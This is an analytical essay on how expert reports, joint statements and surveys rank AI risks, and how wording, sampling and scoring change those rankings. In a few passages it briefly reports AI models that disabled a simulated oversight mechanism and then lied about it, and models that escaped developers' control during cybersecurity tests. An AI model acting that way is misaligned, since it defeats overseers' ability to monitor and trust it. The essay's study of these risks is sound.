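| Malicious use | Biological and chemical weapons | 7 | Several developers could not rule out that models would help novices |
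| Malfunctions | Unreliable systems | 5 | Documented failures, few standard tests for AI agents |
| Malfunctions | Loss of control | 8 | Early signs in laboratories, experts disagree about likelihood |
| Systemic | Effects on jobs | 5 | No effect on total employment, some decline for young workers |
| Systemic | Loss of human autonomy | 7 | Early signs of weaker critical thinking and reliance on AI |

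Page counts are a poor guide to how important the report's eight risks are. Loss of control gets the most pages, but a risk that experts dispute takes longer to explain than one documented in a hundred court cases. Bengio and colleagues state that including a risk does not necessarily mean that it is likely, severe or in need of government action, and that the eight are not an exhaustive survey. The report does not rank the risks, so a minister with money to address only two would have to choose them on other grounds.

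Some experts think that loss of control could lead to human extinction, while others find the scenario implausible. Bengio and colleagues usefully divide the question into three conditions, all of which would have to hold: AI systems become able to undermine human control, they tend to do so, and people deploy them where they have the opportunity. Evidence can then be assessed against one condition at a time. In laboratory tests, for example, models that researchers told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about it. This is some evidence of ability but much weaker evidence of tendency, because the researchers had told the models to put the goal above everything else.

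They handle economists' disagreement about jobs in a similar way. Much of it depends on whether AI will eventually do nearly all tasks more cheaply than people, and whether new kinds of work will appear. In both cases the reader learns what the dispute depends on, but not how many experts are on each side. "Some" and "others" could describe an even split or a handful of dissenters, and a government would probably respond differently to the two.

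The report has also aged quickly. It covers evidence published before December 2025 and describes AI agents as reliable on some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. A short list of frontier risks needs revising more often than a list of older risks, but the report is published once a year.

### The Singapore Consensus

Singapore's government has twice brought researchers together to agree on priorities for AI safety research. Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) describe the first effort in *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. A committee of eight drafted a list from the first International AI Safety Report and earlier frameworks, including the MIT repository and work by Weidinger and colleagues. More than 100 people from 11 countries discussed the draft in April 2025. The committee revised it over several rounds to keep "points of broad consensus",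 and the paper doesn't mention a vote.

Song and colleagues arrange research by the stage at which it helps. *Risk assessment* measures how dangerous a system is, *development* aims to make it trustworthy, and *control* covers monitoring it and stepping in after release. They leave out research on policy and on narrow systems such as self-driving cars. They also say technical solutions are necessary but not sufficient for safety.

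*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) is the second edition and followed a meeting in May 2026 with participants from 13 countries. It adds a fourth area, *societal resilience*, meaning preparation for the failures and misuse that prevention does not stop. In 2025 this was the last subsection under control. Bengio and colleagues made it a separate area because incidents kept growing despite efforts at prevention. They also name three priorities as critical after the past year's events: misuse, the safety of models that anyone can download, and AI systems that resist oversight. On the third, they go further than the International AI Safety Report did five months earlier, calling AI behaviour that undermines control "a major challenge to safety testing in practice".

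For policymakers, they sort the research into seven areas: cyber misuse, biological and chemical security, child safety and image-based abuse, mental health and consumer protection, AI agents in the economy, downloadable models, and loss of control. They give no reason for the order, and job losses and discrimination have no heading of their own.

These are priorities for research, and a large risk can deserve little research. In the entry on child safety, Bengio and colleagues report that sexual abuse material made with AI has increased greatly, but they describe the science as comparatively mature. The main obstacle to progress is that companies have not adopted common standards and safeguards. A further research grant might therefore prevent less harm here than in a field where nobody yet knows what works, even if the harm to children is greater today. An official deciding where to send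 inspectors could need the opposite ranking.

The two Singapore documents and the International AI Safety Report broadly agree about misuse and loss of control, but they share contributors, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it would be from independent groups. Bengio chairs the report and sat on both Singapore committees. Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang also sat on both committees and are senior advisers to the report. Stephen Casper and Sören Mindermann, two of the three lead writers of the 2026 Singapore document, worked on the report as well. Many of them are leading experts and would be natural choices for any such group.

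### How joint signature shapes a list

When many people sign one text, the procedure for agreeing on it affects what it can contain. Writers with full discretion can include a risk that half their advisers doubt, as long as they report the doubt, but a group that keeps only points of broad consensus will tend to drop whatever a few members oppose. The Singapore lists favour research that companies and countries can share without losing much competitive advantage, and a demand to slow AI development would have been unlikely to survive the rounds of comments.

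People can usually only sign or decline an open letter. Suppose an organiser invites 1,000 experts, a tenth of them object to any given claim, and objections to different claims are independent. If experts sign only when they accept every claim, a letter with *n* claims gets 1,000 × 0.9ⁿ signatures. One claim gets 900, five get about 590 and ten get about 350. An organiser who wants many names has good reason to cut the letter to one sentence.

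Real signatories are less strict than that. The best evidence comes from the "pause letter", which the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risk, published in March 2023. It called for a six-month halt to training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, and gained over 50,000 signatures within two months. In *Why They're Worried*, the MIT students Struckman and Kupiec (2023) investigated what the early signatories had meant by signing. Many of these signatories were experts whom the institute had approached personally. The students sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 people.

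Hardly any of the signatories expected a pause. They signed to get the attention of regulators and the public, or to give companies an excuse to slow down. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line", and Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought that both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. One anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter. Benjamin Rosman, a professor in South Africa, said he had weighed up the letter and found that "on average" it matched his beliefs.

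Their reasons for concern also differed from those in the letter, which had stressed the danger of losing control of powerful AI. A few interviewees shared that fear, including James Koppel, who argued that even a 1% chance of wiping out humanity would be enough reason not to proceed. Many others talked about misinformation, fraud, emotional attachment to chatbots, badly paid data workers or the concentration of power in a few companies. Most mentioned job losses. Vardi said that "doomsday is not upon us" and urged attention to the "clear and present danger".

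The sample is small and far from random. About three-quarters of the people contacted did not contribute, and those with unusual reasons for signing may have been more eager to explain them. Struckman and Kupiec don't report how many interviewees held each concern, so we can't use their study to estimate what share of all signatories feared extinction. The study does show that some prominent experts signed a letter whose central argument they did not accept.

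### Does a shared statement show agreement on priority?

The *Statement on AI Risk* looks like better evidence of agreement than the pause letter. It is one sentence long, so nobody could have signed it because they agreed with a different part, and it uses the word "priority". Its signatories include rivals who gain little from agreeing with each other, and company heads who were in effect warning the public about their own products. On this view, when so many informed people choose the same risk for their only joint sentence, they are telling governments what matters most.

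But the organisers chose the risk, and the signatories could only accept or refuse it. Consider 100 experts who each have one greatest concern but would sign statements about others too:

| Concern | Experts who rank it first | Experts who would sign a statement on it |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 40 | 70 |
| Job losses | 35 | 60 |
| Extinction | 25 | 90 |

A statement about extinction could collect the most signatures even if the fewest experts ranked extinction first, because people can agree that an outcome would be terrible and disagree about how likely it is. For example, someone who works full time on voice-cloning fraud and thinks the chance of extinction is 1% could sign in good conscience. This example is hypothetical, and the real signatories may have cared about extinction more than anything else, but their signatures alone don't show whether they did.

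The wording also allows this, since it asks for "a" global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and doesn't compare extinction with any other risk from AI. Assuming the signatories meant the sentence, they agreed at least that the risk of extinction is real enough for governments to work on. That was worth establishing in 2023, when a politician could still suppose that only outsiders believed it. Whether such statements also draw attention away from present harms is a separate dispute.

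To show agreement on priority, a statement would have to commit its signatories to a trade-off between risks. It could say that governments should spend more on preventing extinction than on AI-enabled fraud, job losses and discrimination together. Some of the same people would sign that, but probably far fewer.

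## How surveys produce an order of concerns

Experts who answer a survey don't have to agree on a text, so a survey can show differences that a joint statement hides. But the people running the survey decide whom to ask, how to word the questions and how to count the answers, and each decision can change which risk comes first. Two large surveys of AI researchers produced opposite headlines. The press reported one as showing that researchers see a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, which presents the results of the other, answers "Our survey suggests not".

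### Two surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley, ran the earlier survey in October 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports answers from 2,778 researchers who had published in 2022 at six leading AI conferences and journals. To keep the survey short, the team gave most questions to random subsets of these researchers. One subset of 1,345 people saw a *closed list*, meaning a question with fixed answers. They rated how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years: none, a little, substantial or extreme.

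A team at University College London (UCL) ran the other survey in June and July 2024. O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, included an *open question*, which people answer in their own words: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They received 3,718 answers and sorted them into 51 categories. The five leading concerns in each survey were:

| Grace and colleagues: substantial or extreme concern | Share | O’Donovan and colleagues: greatest worry | Share |
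|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of false information | 86% | Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Manipulation of public opinion | 79% | Misuse | 9.9% |
| Dangerous groups gaining powerful tools | 73% | Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Authoritarian control of populations | 73% | Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
| Worsening economic inequality | 71% | Public misunderstanding of AI | 5.4% |

Existential risk ranked sixteenth in the UCL survey, with 3.4%. Yet 58% of respondents to the AI Impacts survey gave at least a 5% chance to "extremely bad" long-run outcomes, with human extinction as the example.

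### Rating many risks and naming one

All of these results could be true of the same people. Someone can rate all eleven scenarios as an extreme concern but can name only one greatest worry. If false information were everybody's second-greatest worry, every respondent might rate it a substantial concern and nobody would name it as their greatest. As with the *Statement on AI Risk*, a person can take extinction seriously and still worry more about something else.

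The UCL survey allows a fairly direct comparison of the two formats, because the same people also answered a closed list that O'Donovan and colleagues borrowed from a survey of the British public. They could select several negative effects, and their top three were disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime. In the open answers, misinformation came third, privacy had 4.0%, security 1.2%, the sourcing of training data 1.1% and fraud 0.9%. Part of the difference comes from how the team sorted the open answers, since some fears of cybercrime probably went under malicious use. Much of the rest must come from the question format, because the people and the date were the same.

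Survey researchers have known for decades that listing possible answers can change which concerns people name. For *Problems in the Use of Survey Questions to Measure Public Opinion* (1987), Schuman and Scott asked Americans to name the most important problem facing the country. One random group answered in their own words, and only 2.4% mentioned the energy shortage, the quality of public schools, legalised abortion or pollution. Interviewers offered another group those four problems but told them they could name a different one. Sixty per cent chose one of the four, including 32% who chose schools.

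An open question can mislead too. Schuman and Scott also asked which national or world event or change of the past fifty years had been most important. Only 1.4% of people named the invention of the computer when the question was open, but about 30% chose it from a list. Perhaps those asked the open question assumed it was about wars and politics. Similarly, an AI researcher might leave out a grave risk because it did not come to mind that day or seemed to be the wrong kind of answer.

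A closed list can have the opposite fault and omit something people care about. Public misunderstanding of AI and hype (5.1%) both ranked above existential risk in the UCL answers, but neither was among the eleven scenarios in the AI Impacts survey. Respondents to that survey could add their own scenario, but only 115 (about 9%) did so, according to the 2025 journal version of the paper by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues.

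Neither format shows what researchers think society should do first. O'Donovan and colleagues write that only 3% of researchers "prioritise" existential risks, although they had asked about worry. Researchers can consider a problem important without thinking it should come first. The AI Impacts survey gave respondents a summary of an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that an advanced AI system may give people exactly what they ask for instead of what they want. Of those who answered, 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, but respondents did not generally think it was more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI. Other formats fall between rating everything and naming one item. For example, Saeri and colleagues asked their panel about "top three concerns".

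### How sorting the answers changes the order

Researchers have to turn thousands of written answers into a list. At UCL, one researcher sorted a tenth of the answers into 65 categories, which the team discussed and reduced to 51. The team sorted the rest by hand because an experiment with automatic sorting had not helped. They do not report how often two people would put the same answer in the same category.

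The boundaries between categories are sometimes unclear. The team defined malicious use as intentional harm and misuse as incorrect or inappropriate use, but their example of misuse, an answer about a powerful tool "in the wrong hands", sounds much more like malice. Moving such answers to malicious use would widen its lead, while moving a few dozen answers the other way would put misuse first. Malicious use leads by only 0.7 percentage points, a gap of about the size that chance alone would often produce in a sample this large.

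Existential risk is even more sensitive to the sorting, because related worries have categories of their own:

| Category | Share | Example from an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment and control | 4.0% | Using AI for high-stakes decisions without knowing that it is aligned with human interests |
| Existential risk | 3.4% | "Rogue AI taking over, human extinction" |
| Advanced AI | 2.0% | Artificial general intelligence |
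| Disempowerment | 1.0% | Humans losing power as AI systems become more capable |

An answer could go into as many as three categories, so a reader can't simply add these shares. The shares for the whole list add up to about 137%, so the average answer was in about 1.4 categories. If no answer was in more than one of the four categories above, a combined category would hold 10.4%, almost level with malicious use. If the four overlapped as much as possible, it would hold only 4.0%. The true figure is somewhere in between and can't be worked out from the published totals.

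Combining categories also raises the total for other concerns. Nearly 25% of the answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use, far more than the 10.4% at most for the four categories in the table. The UCL survey therefore supports the conclusion that most researchers in 2024 worried most about something other than losing control of AI. The 3% figure is much less reliable because it depends on how narrowly the team defined existential risk.

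The categories also mix causes with outcomes. "Malicious use" describes who does the harm, while "existential risk" describes how bad it is. The fear that terrorists will use AI to make a virus that kills billions of people could reasonably go under either or both.

### Who answers

Both teams surveyed authors of research papers. AI Impacts collected names from the six conferences and journals it covered, found 18,459 working email addresses and got 2,778 responses, a rate of 15%. It first tried the survey on a tenth of its list, offering half of that group $50 each. Those offered money responded at a substantially higher rate, so the team extended the offer to everyone. UCL offered no payment and emailed 99,516 authors chosen at random from those who had posted AI-related papers since 2020 on arXiv, a site where researchers share work before journals publish it.

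O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, but that counts all 7,595 people who started the survey. The 4,260 whose answers they analysed are 4.3% of those invited. A low response rate matters little if people who reply think like those who don't, but this is hard to check. O'Donovan and colleagues assume that some self-selection occurred. Grace and colleagues kept their invitations vague to avoid attracting people with strong views, and found that most groups they could compare had responded at similar rates. Only about 10% of their respondents said they had thought extensively about the social effects of smarter-than-human AI. This makes it less likely that campaigners made up much of the sample, but it doesn't rule out smaller differences of opinion between respondents and non-respondents.

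The surveys also sampled different populations. AI Impacts invited people who publish at the main venues for AI research. UCL's sample is wider and includes scientists who apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study its effects. Of UCL's respondents, 77% work at universities or research organisations and 81% are men.

The make-up of the sample can change the order. About 8% of the women in the UCL survey named bias as a worry, but only 4% of the men did. In a sample with equal numbers of men and women, the figure would be about 6%, which would move bias from eighth place to fifth if nothing else changed. Respondents' beliefs about the technology also matter. Of the researchers who thought artificial general intelligence inevitable, 2% named hype, compared with 10% of those who did not. A survey at a conference that mostly attracts researchers who hold this belief would therefore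 produce a different list from one at a conference that attracts sceptics, even if both surveys asked the same questions and everyone responded.

### Wording and the order of items

The AI Impacts survey did not define the word "concern" in its closed list. A researcher might rate deepfakes a substantial concern because they are almost certain to spread, and rate an engineered virus the same way because it could kill millions, even if that is unlikely. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate these reasons in their results. Ranking risks by expected harm would require separate estimates of likelihood and severity.

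The order of the scenarios also depends on which ratings one counts. If one counts both "substantial" and "extreme" ratings, dangerous groups with powerful tools tie with authoritarian rulers for third place. When Grace and colleagues use the same answers but sort the scenarios by "extreme" ratings alone, dangerous groups drop to fifth, behind authoritarian rulers and inequality.

A scenario's wording can change how large a familiar risk appears. Jobs came fourth in the UCL survey, where people could mean any loss of work. The comparable scenario in the AI Impacts list was near-full automation that "leaves most people economically powerless". It came ninth out of eleven by the share of respondents who rated it an extreme concern, and 47% rated it substantial or extreme. Researchers may well worry about unemployment and still doubt that this scenario will happen within thirty years.

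AI Impacts tested wording directly when it asked about extinction. It gave each respondent one of three questions at random:

| What would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Mean | Median | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 16.2% | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 19.4% | 10% | 51% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 14.4% | 5% | 41% |

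Loss of control is one way AI advances could lead to extinction, so extinction from loss of control cannot be more probable than extinction from AI advances overall. Yet respondents asked about loss of control gave higher probabilities on average than those asked about AI advances in general. With samples of 1,321 and 661, the difference between the means is unlikely to be due to chance. Naming a cause may make an outcome easier to picture, and so make it seem more likely. A ranking based on these answers would place loss of control above the broader risk that includes it.

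Other changes in wording had larger effects. Half of the respondents who forecast when machines would outperform humans at every task gave a probability for each of several years, and the other half gave a year for each of several probabilities. The 50% point was 34 years away with the first method and 17 with the second. Grace and colleagues also cite an experiment in which Karger and colleagues asked college graduates, in different ways, to estimate existential risk from AI. The answers differed by a factor of nearly a million, and were much lower when people had seen the odds of some rare events for comparison. AI researchers probably estimate small probabilities more consistently than the average graduate, but it would be rash to rely on the difference between 3% and 5% in such a survey.

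An item's position in a closed list also affects how often people choose it. Krosnick and Alwin (1987), in *An Evaluation of a Cognitive Theory of Response-Order Effects in Survey Measurement*, studied a question that asked Americans to choose the most desirable qualities in a child from a printed list of 13. People chose a quality more often when it appeared near the top. Krosnick and Alwin suggested that people often settle for the first acceptable answers instead of weighing every one. Showing the items to each person in a random order spreads the advantage of an early position evenly across the items, but it does not make people read more carefully.

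### Time horizon

AI's rank among other risks can depend on the time horizon a survey uses. For its *Global Risks Report 2026*, the World Economic Forum asked more than 1,300 experts from business, government, academia and civil society to rate the likely severity of 33 global risks over two years and over ten. "Adverse outcomes of AI technologies" ranked 30th over two years and fifth over ten.

An editor could take either "experts rank AI near the bottom" or "experts rank AI in the top five" from the same report, depending on whether the ranking covers the near term or the next ten years. The difference is plausible, because some harms from AI could take years to build up, while a trade war can begin next month. But a risk's rank also depends on the other risks on the list. If experts expect a war to have ended within ten years, AI can move up without anyone rating it as more severe.

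The two-year rank also leaves out some of the harm AI does, because misinformation and disinformation is a separate entry, as is cyber insecurity. AI contributes to both. Misinformation and disinformation ranked second over two years and fourth over ten, so a minister who looked only at the entry with "AI" in its name would miss the AI-related harm that these experts considered most pressing.

The two surveys of AI researchers also differ in time frame. AI Impacts asked about the next thirty years, while UCL asked what worries people now and set no period. A researcher who expects dangerous AI systems in fifteen years might rate them an extreme concern on the AI Impacts list and still answer "fake news" in the UCL survey.

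### Does the AI Impacts survey favour alarming answers?

Several researchers have argued that the AI Impacts survey was biased towards extinction. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading the questions. He told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". In particular, some required respondents to assume that machines would eventually be able to outperform humans at every task. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and later regretted it, because the survey asked about extinction without specifying how AI might cause it. O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking for probabilities at all. They think this treats researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, and hides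 how uncertain and varied researchers' views are.

Critics also point out that AI Impacts has received funding from Open Philanthropy and others connected to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and has become increasingly concerned with existential risk. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, criticised the sample for leaving out the main AI ethics conferences.

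Katja Grace, who led the survey, replied that it is important to find out whether most researchers consider existential risk a concern, though not "to the exclusion of all else". She said that she had written about the arguments against expecting AI to cause extinction, and that views at AI Impacts vary more than people think. The team had also responded to criticism of its earlier surveys by inviting more people and adding four publication venues. In the paper, Grace and colleagues write that they tested several wordings because framing can influence the answers, and they warn readers not to treat the forecasts as a reliable guide to the truth.

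Dietterich's point about assumed superhuman machines applies to the question about "extremely bad" outcomes, which had a median answer of 5%. But the three questions about extinction did not contain that assumption, and their medians were 5% or 10%, so the assumption cannot explain the worrying figures. Despite the survey's supposed slant, a catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with badly set goals ranked seventh out of eleven scenarios by extreme concern, and false information ranked first.

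Van Erven's objection is harder to answer. A question about extinction that names no mechanism leaves each person to imagine a different one, and some may put down 5% because they have no idea. Dietterich doubts that most people who answer such surveys analyse the risk carefully, and respondents to the AI Impacts survey did not have to justify their numbers. Dietterich himself refused to take part. If many others who thought the questions slanted also refused, the survey would overstate concern, and comparing response rates between universities and companies would not reveal it.

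O'Donovan and colleagues also have a point of view. They present AI as a "normal" technology and recommend work on existing concerns "rather than speculating on future potential risks". Their open question doesn't suggest any particular answer, but they counted existential risk separately from alignment and control, which produced the small number in their abstract. A fairer test would put both questions to the same people, in random order, and publish the results under several ways of grouping the answers.

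### What has changed since 2024

Both surveys are old by the standards of AI. As Tech Brew (2025) noted, UCL finished its survey before companies released reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. The AI Impacts survey is even older. Researchers who answered in 2023 or 2024 had not seen AI agents doing a day's work on their own or breaking into outside companies during tests.

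The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, had the same problem with a survey of people working in national security. IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* reports that 61% of them put the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above their threshold for continuing to push for US leadership in AI. The survey closed before recent incidents in which developers lost control of advanced models during cybersecurity work. Mariami Tkeshelashvili, the report's lead author, was sure that these incidents "would have influenced the results", and said that many respondents had already revised their predictions in the preceding months.

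Opinion about the pace of AI also seems to have moved. In November 2026, Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* reported a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. In the AI Impacts survey three years earlier, 35% said slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 38% said faster. The questions differ, though, because someone could feel most optimistic about slower progress without wanting anyone to impose it. The change is probably real, given how much has happened, but its size is uncertain. Wanting a slower pace also doesn't show which risk a researcher fears most, since job losses, cyberattacks and extinction are all reasons to slow down.

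### Researchers and the public

Researchers are far more enthusiastic about AI than the public is, but they have some of the same worries. O’Donovan and colleagues compared their results with a 2023 survey of the British public by the Office for National Statistics:

| | AI researchers | British public |
|---|---|---|
| Risks outweigh benefits | 9% | 28% |
| AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives | Under 1% | 36% |
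| Top three negative effects | Disinformation, use of data without consent, cybercrime | The same three |
| Fourth negative effect | Less social interaction | Worse customer service |

Both groups chose from the same closed list, so their shared top three is good evidence that they recognise the same dangers. But the list may also have helped create the agreement by limiting everyone to the same few dangers. The British public never answered the open question, so nobody knows whether their answers in their own words would have matched the researchers' as closely. The researchers also came from 92 countries, though O’Donovan and colleagues found no substantial differences when they checked the British researchers separately.

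In the United States, a larger gap appears over jobs. The Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares a sample of the public with 1,013 AI experts. Inaccurate information from AI was a high concern for 66% of the public and 70% of experts, and bias in AI decisions was a high concern for 55% of each group. But 56% of the public were highly concerned about job losses, compared with 25% of experts. Job losses therefore rank almost level with bias among the public but far below it among experts.

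An AI expert is more likely than a truck driver or a call-centre worker to gain from automation, so the two can agree about what AI will do and still differ about how much it should worry them. A difference in concern therefore doesn't show that the public simply knows less. The wording of the questions could also matter. Grace and colleagues found that concern about unemployment was 50% in one American poll from 2023 and 68% in another, and suggested that people might consider the more extreme descriptions less likely. That explanation doesn't fit these two polls very well, because the one that mentioned "mass unemployment" got the higher figure.

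Even the way surveys count people with no opinion can create a gap between experts and the public. In the UCL survey, 47% of university researchers and 43% of those in industry said AI companies should need explicit permission to train their models on people's work, compared with 37% of the British public in another poll. But 25% of the public answered "don't know", compared with only 5% of the researchers. Among people who gave an opinion, the public's share rises to 49%, about the same as the researchers'.

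By October 2026, AI escaping human control was a leading concern among Americans. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about 8 in 10 adults considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Almost as many wanted it to protect workers, about half wanted it to promote innovation, and slightly fewer cared about competition with China. Only 4% of UCL's researchers had named alignment and control as a worry, but they were asked two years earlier, in an open question that allowed one answer and did not mention the government. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the reporters that his "No. 1 concern" was losing jobs, including his own, though the poll's format would have let him rate human control just as highly.

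## How likelihood and severity are scored and combined

Because ratings of concern mix likelihood with severity, some researchers ask about the two separately. Ranking the risks then requires combining the answers, and different ways of combining the same answers can produce different rankings. Saeri and colleagues had 272 experts score the 24 risks from the MIT repository, and their study is detailed enough to compare some of these rankings.

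### The 2026 Delphi study

Saeri and colleagues ran a *Delphi study*, an anonymous survey with several rounds in which experts see the group's answers and reasons and may revise their own. The experts gave their first scores in September 2025. In October and November, they could revise them after seeing charts of the group's scores, anonymous comments from others, and AI-generated summaries of comments. Anonymity makes it harder to defer to a famous colleague, and the comments help clear up disagreements that arise only because people read a definition differently. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

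The experts came from 37 countries. To take part, they needed either two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to work on AI risk. For most questions, they scored only the risks they said they knew about. Environmental harm had 34 raters, while lack of transparency had 163.

MIT FutureTech's *Severity Likelihood Heatmap* reproduces the main question, "how likely is each of the following levels of harm to occur" between 2025 and 2030. Experts divided 100 points among five levels. The full scale describes ten kinds of harm, including these three:

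| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Minor violations at most |
| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
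| 5. Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse |

If a risk could cause several kinds of harm, experts were instructed to use the highest severity level that any of them reached. A loss of $100 billion that injures nobody therefore counts as much as a disaster that kills a million people and ends democracy worldwide.

Experts scored each risk under two scenarios. In *business as usual*, organisations and governments add no new measures against AI risks. In *pragmatic mitigations*, they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

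### Expected severity

The researchers reduce the five probabilities to one number, the *expected severity*. They multiply each level by its probability and add up the results, as MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* explains. If p₁ is the probability of negligible harm, p₂ of minor harm and so on, then

expected severity = 1 × p₁ + 2 × p₂ + 3 × p₃ + 4 × p₄ + 5 × p₅.

MIT FutureTech gives the example of a risk with a 20% chance of negligible harm, 30% of minor, 30% of substantial, 15% of severe and 5% of catastrophic harm. Scoring these levels from 1 to 5 and weighting each score by its probability gives an expected severity of 0.2 + 0.6 + 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.25 = 2.55, about halfway between minor and substantial.

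Averaged over the experts who scored each risk, these were the five most severe under business as usual:

| Risk | Experts in the field | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe (95% interval) | Mean severity if not catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 3.08 |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 3.19 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 3.09 |
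| Power centralisation | 80 | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 3.13 |
| False information | 71 | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) | 3.21 |

The label "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people who deliberately use AI to cause harm. "Dangerous capabilities" covers what an AI system is able to do, such as deceive people or design weapons, whether the harm comes from misuse, the system's own goals or an accident. Saeri and colleagues accept that the two overlap, and that an AI system helping someone make a bioweapon plausibly belongs in both.

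The five have nearly the same mean severity. The first three are equal to two decimal places, and the gap between first and fifth would close if the average rater moved 2.5 of the 100 points from "substantial" to "catastrophic".

### Several orders from one panel

Sorting the five risks by their chance of catastrophe moves weapons and cyberattacks up to second place and competitive dynamics down to fourth. The last column of the table gives the mean with catastrophes excluded, calculated from the two columns before it. For dangerous capabilities, catastrophes contribute 0.215 × 5 = 1.075 to the mean of 3.49. Dividing the remaining 2.415 by the remaining 78.5% of the points gives 3.08. Ranking by this measure exactly reverses the order by catastrophe, putting false information first and dangerous capabilities last. Some reversal was inevitable because the five means are nearly equal, so a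 risk with fewer catastrophic points must have a higher average across its other points. Still, a consumer protection agency could reasonably start with false information and a civil defence agency with dangerous capabilities.

The differences in the chance of catastrophe are also uncertain. Dangerous capabilities is half a percentage point above weapons and cyberattacks, but both intervals are at least nine points wide, so the difference is too small to rank one above the other. The 8.7-point gap between dangerous capabilities and false information is probably not just chance, although their intervals overlap slightly. The intervals show how much the averages might change with a different sample of similar experts, not how far the experts might be from the truth.

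These five are not the five risks with the highest chance of catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues report that mitigation would cut the chance of catastrophe from AI misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals that conflict with people's) by eight percentage points to 9%, which implies a chance of about 17% without it. They put governance failure at about 14%. Both rank above false information, which is seventh at best.

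Some press reports mixed up the lists. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) presented the five most severe risks as the five most probable. International Business Times' *Scientists Were Asked About Top AI-Related Risks* (2026) called the same five the experts' "top five concerns", although the experts' top concerns came from a separate question with a different result. Its headline also said that one in five scientists think AI could develop dangerous capabilities, but 21.5% is the experts' average probability, which would be the same if every expert had answered 21.5%. That probability was for a catastrophe from such capabilities, which some experts may have thought AI already had.

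Two more orders come from the second scenario and from the question about concerns:

| Place | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe with mitigations | Chosen among top three concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dangerous capabilities (3.49) | Dangerous capabilities (12%) | Weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%) |
| 2 | Competitive dynamics (3.49) | Weapons and cyberattacks (12%) | Power centralisation (23.5%) |
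| 3 | Weapons and cyberattacks (3.49) | Environmental harm (12%) | Disinformation and influence (22.1%) |
| 4 | Power centralisation (3.47) | Inequality and unemployment (11%) | Loss of consensus reality (21.6%) |
| 5 | False information (3.44) | Power centralisation (11%) | Dangerous capabilities (21.6%) |

With mitigations, the mean severity of every risk fell by between 0.36 and 0.53. The chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics fell from 16.6% to 7%, well below the leading group. Environmental harm and inequality moved into the top five, perhaps because they are harder to mitigate. One expert wrote that large models will keep using energy, and another thought inequality was too deeply rooted in economic systems to reduce easily. Even with mitigations, the experts gave all 24 risks at least a 5% chance of catastrophe.

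Saeri and colleagues caution that the falls may not measure tractability, so they may not help someone decide where to spend money. Experts may believe that mitigation works best against the risks with the largest falls, or that it has already begun, and the highest figures also have the most room to fall. Room to fall can't be the whole explanation, because competitive dynamics started about five percentage points below dangerous capabilities and fell just as far. Its chance of catastrophe fell by 58% of its starting value, compared with 44% for dangerous capabilities. The researchers deliberately kept the scenario description short, so one expert may have imagined a treaty and another a voluntary code. One panellist wondered how much of the change came from a habit of subtracting round numbers.

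When asked which risks concerned them most, all the experts could choose up to three of the 24, whatever their field. Their choices were spread out. If everyone had picked three at random, about 12.5% of experts would have chosen each risk, and the most commonly chosen risk got only a little more than twice that share. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth for concern but 20th for severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that experts may have reacted to well-publicised risks outside their own fields, or worried about harms that the severity scale misses. The second explanation fits overreliance well, because the definition of overreliance includes emotional dependence and weaker social ties, and none of the scale's ten kinds of harm covers loneliness.

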